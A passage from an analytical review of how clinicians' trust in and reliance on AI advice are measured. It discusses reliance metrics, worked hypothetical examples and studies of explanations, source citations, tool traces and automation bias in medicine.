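Questionnaires also predict behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. It warns that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. The participants in 20 of those experiments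 were novices, so most of these measures have had little testing on professionals.

### One hundred cases before and after an explanation

The simplest behavioural measures need only the advice, the final decision and the right answer:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

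In a hypothetical example, doctors decide 100 cases with a system that is right in 80. The developers then add an explanation to each recommendation, and the doctors decide 100 similar cases. More than one treatment can be acceptable, so a doctor who rejects a right recommendation may still decide correctly. When the doctors reject a recommendation, they decide correctly half the time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
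| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 6 (30%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gap between the two percentages | 40 points | 15 points |
| Recommendations rejected | 38 | 8 |
| Correct decisions after rejecting advice | 19 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 75 | 80 |

The explanation raised correct decisions from 75 to 80, but it also made doctors worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the over-reliance rate rose from 30% to 80%. A developer and a critic could therefore give opposite accounts of its effect, both truthful. The doctors followed 30 more recommendations than before, of which 20 were right and 10 wrong. Their own judgement would have been right in 15 of those 30 cases, so following the advice gained them five correct decisions. They would also have reached 80 by following every recommendation without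 evaluating it.

The result also holds when there are only two options and one right answer. The same choices would then give 70 correct decisions before the explanation (56 + 14) and 80 after it (76 + 4). Doctors who followed 92 recommendations picked at random would make about 75 correct decisions, so much of the improvement comes from following more advice.

For such two-option decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues separate how much people rely on advice from how well they choose which advice to follow. Their measure of quality is:

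(correct decisions − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

The best and worst totals are those possible with the same number of recommendations followed. Without the explanation, the doctors followed 62 recommendations, which could have produced anything from 42 to 82 correct decisions, so their 70 correct decisions score 0.7. With the explanation, they followed 92, the range was 72 to 88, and their 80 correct decisions score 0.5, so the quality of their reliance fell even though their accuracy rose.

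Real experiments can produce a milder version of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often participants followed advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

#### When the cost of errors decides

Whether the explanation in the table did more good than harm depends on which errors it prevented and which it caused. Without it, the doctors made 6 errors by following wrong advice and 19 after rejecting advice. With it, they made 16 and 4. If an error of the first kind does c times as much harm as one of the second, the total harm is:

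- Without the explanation: 6c + 19
- With the explanation: 16c + 4

The totals are equal when c is 1.5. Suppose the system's errors include recommending adenosine for patients with severe asthma, while the doctors' own errors mostly involve choosing a safe drug that works more slowly. Then c is probably well above 1.5, in which case the explanation does net harm despite the five extra correct decisions. If the doctors' own errors are just as dangerous as the system's, the explanation helps.

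#### Silence as advice

These counts also depend on what researchers treat as a recommendation. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, hypothesize, without data of their own, that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance, whether or not they know how often the system misses a danger. If the drug checker gives no warning because the summary omits the asthma, a doctor who gives adenosine is relying on the absence of a warning, and a trial that counts only responses to warnings won't record that reliance.

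### The doctor's answer before the advice

A doctor who gives adenosine after the system recommends it may have already been about to give it, or may have switched from verapamil because of the recommendation. The over-reliance rate counts both cases the same way.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

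| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

This gives two measures:

- Relative AI reliance = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

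A perfect score on both is 1. Nobody can calculate either from the 100-case table, because it contains no first answers.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a statistically borderline result. Relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance. Average trust scores were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off, in which explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

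The choice of cases also affects whether people's trust appears calibrated. The hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that its advice was wrong in half of them, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. Including many errors gives a more precise measure of whether people notice them. But someone whose trust matched the model's usual accuracy would have trusted its advice in the study too much.

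Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include one and that people may cling to what they first wrote. Committing to an answer can also make people less likely to accept wrong advice, so the measurement may change the behaviour it is meant to record. Leaving out cases where doctor and system agree hides the risk that, when both are wrong at first, their agreement may stop the doctor from looking further.

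### The best use of the same information

None of these measures shows how well the doctors could have done. If nothing in a case reveals that the advice is wrong, following it may be the best choice available, yet it still counts as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and calculate four quantities:

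- R₀, the baseline: the better of always using the person's answer and always using the AI's.
- R, the benchmark: the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- Rₘ: the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does.
- B: the real person's score.

The most that combining the two can add is Δ = R − R₀. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ, from following the AI too often or too seldom
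- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ, from following it in the wrong cases

Suppose doctors alone would get 70 of 100 cases right, the system alone 80, and the ideal decision-maker 90. The ideal decision-maker would get 88 if forced to follow the system as often as the doctors do. The doctors get 82 when using the system. Δ is then 90 − 80 = 10, the reliance loss is (90 − 88)/10 = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (88 − 82)/10 = 0.6. Telling these doctors to trust the system a little more or less could recover at most two cases, whereas helping them see which recommendations are wrong could recover six.

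The scores can reflect how serious each error is, rather than just count correct answers. For example, a hospital could subtract more points for choosing adenosine in severe asthma than for choosing a slow but safe drug.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with questions from a law-school admission test and found that people fell short of ideal performance mainly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than was ideal, but this over-reliance, which the original researchers had suggested was why explanations failed to help, had very little effect on performance. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their answers would have added almost nothing, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

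The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as it is with patients. If the analyst treats each case as unique, the ideal decision-maker knows every outcome in advance, which sets the benchmark too high. Grouping similar cases avoids this but may set the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues mainly used the first method and confirmed their conclusions with the second.

They also assume that an explanation gives the ideal decision-maker no information beyond the case and the recommendation. This assumption fits a list of influential words better than a retrieved guideline passage, which may tell a doctor something new. Combining people and AI does seem to have potential benefits in medicine. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a related benchmark to chest X-rays and finds that five AI models each add information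 to radiologists' reports, and that the reports add information to the models.

### Whether trust is the right target

One can object that doctors' trust is irrelevant, because patients are affected by what doctors do. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. A system that led doctors to make good decisions would serve patients better than one that led to bad decisions, even if doctors trusted the first system less.

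This objection is right for testing the fifth premise, where reliance should be the main outcome. But trust still helps explain why doctors rely on a system as they do. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, as it is for a doctor who can't read five components' messages for every patient. Trust also carries over from one case to the next. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how frequent, unspecific alerts can lower clinicians' trust, and how clinicians then override many drug warnings. A trial of single decisions may miss this gradual change.

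### Judging a case without other evidence

A harder objection is that doctors may be unable to calibrate their trust in single cases. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people might recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all of a system's errors are random, nobody can do better than to always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, or never follow it if it is less accurate.

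Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. If it draws the path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit shows little about whether either of the others is nearer. They also object to judging reliance on an AI by whether its answer turned out to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

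On their view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision without being faithful. If the synthesiser chose verapamil because of a memorised exam question but cites the patient's asthma, the doctor can still check that the patient has asthma and judge whether that is a good reason for the choice. So the fifth premise could hold for some decisions where the recorded messages didn't determine the output.

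Doctors often have evidence of their own. If the record reader leaves a patient's asthma out of its summary, the doctor can check the summary against the notes or ask the patient. To check whether verapamil is the better choice for her, the doctor must also weigh the alternatives. A trial that shows doctors only the system's output, without the notes or a patient to question, may find that they distinguish poorly between good and bad advice because they had nothing to check it against.

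## What showing sources and steps does to clinicians' trust

Researchers have shown clinicians an AI's sources, its tool calls and facts about its training. Clinicians usually say they trust the AI more, or prefer it, when they can see these things. Most of the studies can't show whether clinicians placed the extra trust in correct answers.

### Links from each claim to a guideline

The largest increase in trust comes from a randomised trial of atomic fact-checking, which splits an answer into single claims and links each one to a guideline passage. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) collected 7,476 ratings from 356 clinicians of their trust in AI recommendations for treating cancer. With fact-checking, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%.

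Fact-checking had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.94 in the trial. Cohen's d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking was higher than about 83% of the ratings without it. More traditional explanations had effects of 0.25 to 0.50, which correspond to about 60% to 69%.

The trial's abstract doesn't indicate whether any recommendations were wrong, and it gives no separate trust figures for right and wrong ones. The meaning of the result depends on both. If every recommendation was right, the clinicians began by distrusting about three-quarters of good advice, and fact-checking corrected much of that. If a fifth were wrong, clinicians could have reached a trust level of 66.5% while trusting all of the wrong recommendations or none of them.

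*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) explains that a trust study needs wrong answers because when a model is nearly always right, people who believe everything it writes are too, and every kind of explanation seems to work. The experiment therefore controls how often the model is right. It compares answers shown alone with answers shown beside the model's full reasoning or a summary of it.

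Links could well help clinicians spot errors, since they make individual claims quicker to check. But they don't reveal an omission such as the missing asthma, and a doctor who opens them may trust a wrong recommendation of adenosine more than a doctor who never saw them would.

Six of the trial's eleven authors also worked on the method, according to the author list of Vladika and colleagues. This overlap doesn't invalidate the randomisation, but replication by another group would be valuable.

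#### Source previews in urology

In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl, Hetz and colleagues compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot they had built for urology. UroBot retrieves guideline passages, cites them within its answer and shows a preview of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed both systems in ten rounds of cancer cases.

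| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources attributed properly | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot when asked about trust. They had good reason, because 28% of ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated and 83% didn't name a specific section.

UroBot was also more accurate than ChatGPT, so the urologists may have preferred it as much for its better answers as for its previews. Trusting the more accurate system is sensible, but that only matches trust to average reliability. None of these figures shows whether the urologists trusted UroBot less when it was wrong. The previews may also have made UroBot's recommendations look more correct, since the urologists were judging both the previews and the recommendations. Showing UroBot's answers to some urologists with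 the previews and to others without them would separate these effects.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. In one comparison, only one clinician read 16 pairs of explanations, without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 13 pairs and called the other three ties. The clinician also rated whether each explanation identified missing information that could change the decision. Such information could help a doctor decide when to doubt a match, but asking which explanation is more useful doesn't test whether it does.

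### A model that shows its searches

Yan and colleagues provide unusually detailed figures on right and wrong answers. They took 315 cases, each requiring an image, from medical exams, textbooks and image quizzes. Three physicians compared the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 with and without tools. The traces had no model names, but a trace full of searches is easy to recognise.

Physicians preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases (84.1%). The preference was strongest for treatment decisions (89.6%) and weakest for diagnosis (79.1%). Yet the model with tools was right in only 110 cases (34.9%), even though it could name up to five answers to each question. At least 155 of the 265 preferred traces (58%) therefore led to a wrong answer, since at most 110 could have led to a right one.

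Physicians who preferred such a trace weren't necessarily mistaken, because they were comparing two traces and the model without tools was right even less often. But the researchers asked which model's professional competence they were willing to trust, and the physicians could reject both.

Their rejections were more informative. Physicians rejected the tool-using trace in 50 cases, and the published counts imply that at least 44 of these (88%) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 65% of all cases. A rejected trace was therefore a useful warning, but at most 50 of the 205 wrong answers had one. The counts also don't show that reading the trace exposed the error, because a physician who already knew the answer was wrong might have rejected the trace for that reason.

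#### What a forced ranking can show

The physicians also ranked the final answers of three models by how willing they would be to adopt them. The third model was GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing its reasoning. Yan and colleagues count ranking an answer first as trust, and ranking it second or third as distrust. Ranking a wrong answer first is therefore over-reliance, and ranking a right answer lower is what they call aversion.

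| Answer | o3 with tools: ranked first | o3 without tools: ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 105 of 110 (95%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| Wrong | 49 of 205 (24%) | 67 of 245 (27%) |

These figures depend on the rule that physicians must rank exactly one of the three answers first. Suppose two models recommend verapamil for the patient with asthma and the third recommends adenosine. A physician might be willing to follow either verapamil answer but has to rank one of them second, and the study counts that one as distrusted. If all three models recommend adenosine, a physician who would follow none of them still has to rank one first, which the study counts as over-reliance.

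The rule could explain all the apparent aversion to the model without tools. Physicians ranked 37 of its 70 right answers below first place. When the model with tools was right, its answer nearly always came first, so any other right answer had to rank lower. The published figures are consistent with an equally correct answer having ranked first in all 37 cases.

This weakens the study's main result on calibration. Yan and colleagues count 54 errors of both kinds for the model with tools and 104 for the model without, a statistically clear difference. Of the 50 additional errors, 32 are right answers that physicians ranked second or third. The other 18 are wrong answers they ranked first, but the model without tools also gave more wrong answers. The rate of over-reliance, the share of wrong answers ranked first, was 23.9% with tools and 27.4% without, a difference that could easily be due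 to chance.

The 23.9% also doesn't estimate how often a physician would follow wrong advice. Ranking the three answers at random would put a third of all wrong answers first. The physicians did better than that, and they put 95% of the right answers first, so they could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Their own medical knowledge may account for that. To find out what the visible searches contributed, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without the trace, and allow them to reject every answer.

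The ranking is also based on what physicians said they would do, since nobody had to treat a patient or commit to a diagnosis before seeing the answers. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether each answer was right by checking whether it contained the reference answer.

#### Reasons for trusting or rejecting a trace

Yan and colleagues used the physicians' notes and the model's tool logs to identify the main reason for each judgement.

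| Reason for preferring the trace | Cases | Reason for rejecting it | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cited guidelines or literature | 119 | Went round in circles | 21 |
| Pointed to the relevant part of an image | 69 | Misapplied what it had retrieved | 15 |
| Corrected itself | 66 | Misread the image or didn't connect it with the text | 10 |
| Used a clinical calculator | 11 | Left contradictory tool results unresolved | 4 |

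Some of these reasons are good indications of whether the answer is right. Physicians can catch misapplied evidence only if they can see it, and those 15 cases are the study's best argument for showing it. Other reasons are weaker indications, because a model can repeat itself and still recommend the right drug, and a wrong answer can cite a genuine guideline.

The researchers write that pointing to part of an image "proved" that the model was genuinely interpreting it. The tool call shows that the model selected that region, but not that what it found there determined the diagnosis. Physicians who assume it did are treating a plausible explanation as a faithful one.

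### Facts about how a model was built and tested

Designers can also show clinicians whether a model suits the patient in front of them. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested this with 32 physicians and twelve versions of one imaginary patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians had to choose between two treatments, called red and blue to avoid the associations of real drug names. They received the information in stages, and chose again after each:

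1. The results of a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on red did better.
2. A simulated model's predictions for this particular patient.
3. Whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how well it had performed on outside data.
4. In three of the versions, whether the model had passed a replication check, which tested whether its predictions matched the trial's results in a comparable group of ordinary patients.

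Many physicians followed the model before they knew anything about its quality. When it predicted no survival benefit from red for a patient who would have qualified for the trial, 21 of the 32 switched to blue, and 28 did when it also predicted worse side effects.

In the third stage, the physicians rated the model as more reliable, and felt more confident in their choice, when its training data had included similar patients, and both ratings fell when it hadn't. This is closer to calibrated trust than anything in the studies of links and searches, because the same kind of disclosure could raise or lower trust depending on its content.

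Physicians' treatment choices changed less consistently. In one version, 23 physicians switched treatment after seeing the model's prediction, but only three changed their choice again after learning that the model's training data contained no similar patients. Nine did so in another version with the same disclosure.

Hussain and colleagues interpret physicians' readiness to follow the model as a tendency towards automation bias. That's plausible, but their data can't establish it because the simulated patients had no correct treatment. In the version where only three changed, the patient would not have qualified for the trial either, so returning to red would have meant relying on different evidence that also didn't fit. The screen labelled the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's "Patient Level", which may also have made the model look more relevant.

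Physicians didn't need to understand a disclosure to react to it. Their confidence and the model's perceived reliability rose when the model passed the replication check and fell when it failed, most clearly in one of the three versions, yet 20 of the 32 physicians couldn't correctly describe the check afterwards. Doctors can arguably use such a check without understanding it, just as they can act on a laboratory's quality certificate without knowing how the inspectors work. But if they respond only to the result, they depend entirely on whoever issues it, and a vendor could get the same response with a much weaker test.

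Disclosing a model's weakness can even reassure people. One of the six physicians interviewed treated the disclosure that patients were missing from the training data as a disclaimer, and felt more confident because the model was "being honest about it". Only 11.3% of those invited took part, and 29 of the 32 participants were still in training, so experienced specialists might respond differently.

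### How clinicians read what they are shown

A source or a reasoning step can improve a decision only if someone reads it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched twelve clinicians think aloud while they used a language model on difficult cases from real records. The clinicians used it to look up facts such as doses and contraindications in 86% of the encounters, and scanned the answer selectively in 70%. One clinician, who had already settled on an antibiotic plan, scrolled to the dose and ignored the rest, looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

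That habit is efficient and may be adequate for finding a dose. It's a poor way to find a reason against one's own plan, because that reason may be in the paragraph the clinician skips. In the asthma case, a doctor who already intends to give adenosine might stop reading at the passage that recommends it.

Five of the clinicians engaged more closely when the researchers had them first write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. They checked whether the model had understood the main problem, and objected when its advice came in an order that made no clinical sense. The two groups compared were very small and had different instructions, but the comparison suggests that how a doctor asks a question affects how critically they read the answer.

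Clinicians also commented on 14 ways of displaying a recommendation. They liked side-by-side cards and graphs that showed why some options were ruled out. They disliked having to zoom or click for details. Several rejected probabilities, and one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Yet the most popular design used numerical scores, such as a 99 for the antibiotic linezolid in the published example. That score is no easier to justify than a confidence of 63%, but it clearly favors one drug. Clinicians may therefore prefer displays that hide the uncertainty they would need to see to calibrate their trust.

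One participant liked the graph because it let them trace the reasoning "instead of guessing how it got there". But a graph can misrepresent the model's reasoning as much as a written explanation can. If the software draws the graph from an explanation the model wrote after choosing the drug, it shows options being ruled out in an order that may never have occurred.

#### Radiologists with years of practice

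Radiologists who have used one system for years describe a more critical routine. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays daily, and 10 developers of such systems. Several radiologists said they read the film and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then return to the film wherever the two differ. Many wanted to switch the AI's markings on and off so they could do this.

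Both groups thought that heat maps and confidence levels were the most important things to show. One radiologist said of the heat map, "I can see what it saw." But as Ghassemi and colleagues argued, the map doesn't show which feature of the marked area the model used. One developer said that high confidence in a finding doesn't guarantee that the heat map marks the right place.

The developers wanted to show more than the radiologists wanted to see, including short written reports and details of the training data. Radiologists worried about cluttered screens, and one found separate heat maps for tiny findings annoying. But they wanted to know which findings the system was good and bad at. Many had learned this by using it, and now rechecked the findings it often got wrong. Lee and See call this functional specificity. It came more from seeing the system succeed and fail on many patients than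 from explanations of single results.

These are accounts of what people do, which the researchers didn't compare with actual readings. The radiologists had also used different systems and weren't shown a common example. Most participants thought doctors more often trust AI too little than too much, but one radiologist described colleagues who are afraid to argue with the AI and so accept its findings even when it is wrong.

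#### What clinicians expect transparency to do

Surveys ask clinicians to predict their own reactions. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. The paper presents this gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency, but the two statements are about different things, so the gap has no clear meaning. Even if clinicians are right that an explanation would increase their trust, that trust may be no better placed.

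Reading a model's reasoning may help physicians judge how good the model is overall. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine cases written by language models and other physicians. Their opinion of a model's ability rose with its scores on standard medical tests, but by less and less as scores improved. Perhaps physicians can't see the difference between two very strong models, or the tests measure differences that don't matter in practice. A physician who can recognise a strong model may still miss its occasional errors.

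### Displays of separate agents' views

None of these studies showed clinicians the separate views of several agents. Yan and colleagues displayed one model's tool calls. Adams and colleagues displayed sources, as did Carl and colleagues, and Rahdari and colleagues displayed different pictures of a single recommendation. Designers of modular systems can reasonably cite this work as evidence that clinicians like to see sources, but it doesn't show that messages from five components help clinicians decide when to trust the result.

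The studies' findings on reading habits are discouraging for long traces. If clinicians skim one model's answer, few will read four other messages before the synthesiser's recommendation. Visible disagreement might make them look again, as the radiologists say they do when the AI marks something they hadn't noticed. It might instead lower their trust, as contradictory tool results did in four of Yan and colleagues' cases. A unanimous panel could reassure a doctor even when all its members had relied on the same faulty summary.

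A trial could test how showing sources and steps affects trust by giving clinicians the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, and randomly varying what appears beside them: nothing, the sources, each agent's message, or the agents' first votes. It would need to record clinicians' decisions as well as their trust, because the two can diverge. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both for 68 nurses and physicians, who each evaluated 21 short cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found two in which reliance did not change even though the designers had added explanations or fitted the AI into the clinicians' workflow.

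The trial should also record what clinicians open. If one of the wrong recommendations comes from a summary that omits the patient's asthma, this record would let researchers see how many doctors compare the summary with the notes and how many read only the last line.

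## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice

Testing whether clinicians reject wrong advice requires giving them some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

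| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Nobody graded the images without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so those 12 images may have been harder to grade. But that wouldn't explain why the errors leaned towards the suggestions. On the researchers' measure of bias towards grades that were too high, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 and the very experienced group 1.2.

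An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time on those cases. These results support Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

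An explanation might help clinicians reject wrong advice if it reveals that a model is using bad evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who made diagnoses for patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

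The researchers also built biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density didn't restore the lost accuracy. The maps correctly showed the models' fault, but they could help only clinicians who noticed that the marked area was bone and realised that bone density indicates age, not pneumonia.

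### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested advice from a language model with sources attached, which neither of those experiments did. They used CORA, a small modular system for questions about skin disease. One language model plans searches of guidelines and a textbook, and repeats them if the evidence looks insufficient. A second model writes the answer and lists the passages it used.

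Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. They chose an answer by themselves.
2. They saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not.
3. They kept their first answer or changed it.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without CORA to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA.

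The next table covers the cases that test reliance, in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the evidence to settle the question.

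When physicians saw no supporting passage, they rejected 92% of the wrong answers, but also 33 of the 50 right ones. They were responding more to whether an answer appeared supported than to whether it was right.

That strategy was reasonable because the support was informative. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A doctor who relies on such support will usually benefit but will sometimes be badly misled.

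CORA gave the right answer in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), as calculated from the published counts, so the physicians would have scored higher by following it every time. They rejected right advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. (The other six changes from right to wrong came when CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, so they were probably slips or second thoughts.) The physicians therefore lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance, although an over-reliance error may do more harm.

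The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The study included only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to rate the passages as supporting it. To show that the citations caused the reversals, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant and missing citations to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

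### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in which some of the AI advice would contain deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

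Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unmodified for one group and contained errors in three of the six cases for the other. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

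The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference could come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than giving up right ideas. A doctor working alone might also have scored 73%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline. In that study, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

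*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraises studies including the mammography experiment and the ChatGPT trial. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The size of the harm is uncertain, but wrong advice consistently made errors more likely in the experiments, at least when clinicians worked from written cases or images.

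### Why experience sometimes protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of experts and novices. It began as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether pictures showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about ten.

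The researchers randomly varied what people saw with the AI's answer. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

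The written explanation gave the highest average accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Both happened because people accepted more of the AI's answers. Compared with showing only the confidence, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than confidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

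The second experiment set a harder task, asking 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in each picture. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, even when it comes with a convincing explanation.

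This result is weaker than it sounds. The physicians started out naming the right disease only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people in the first experiment started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could drop by much more.

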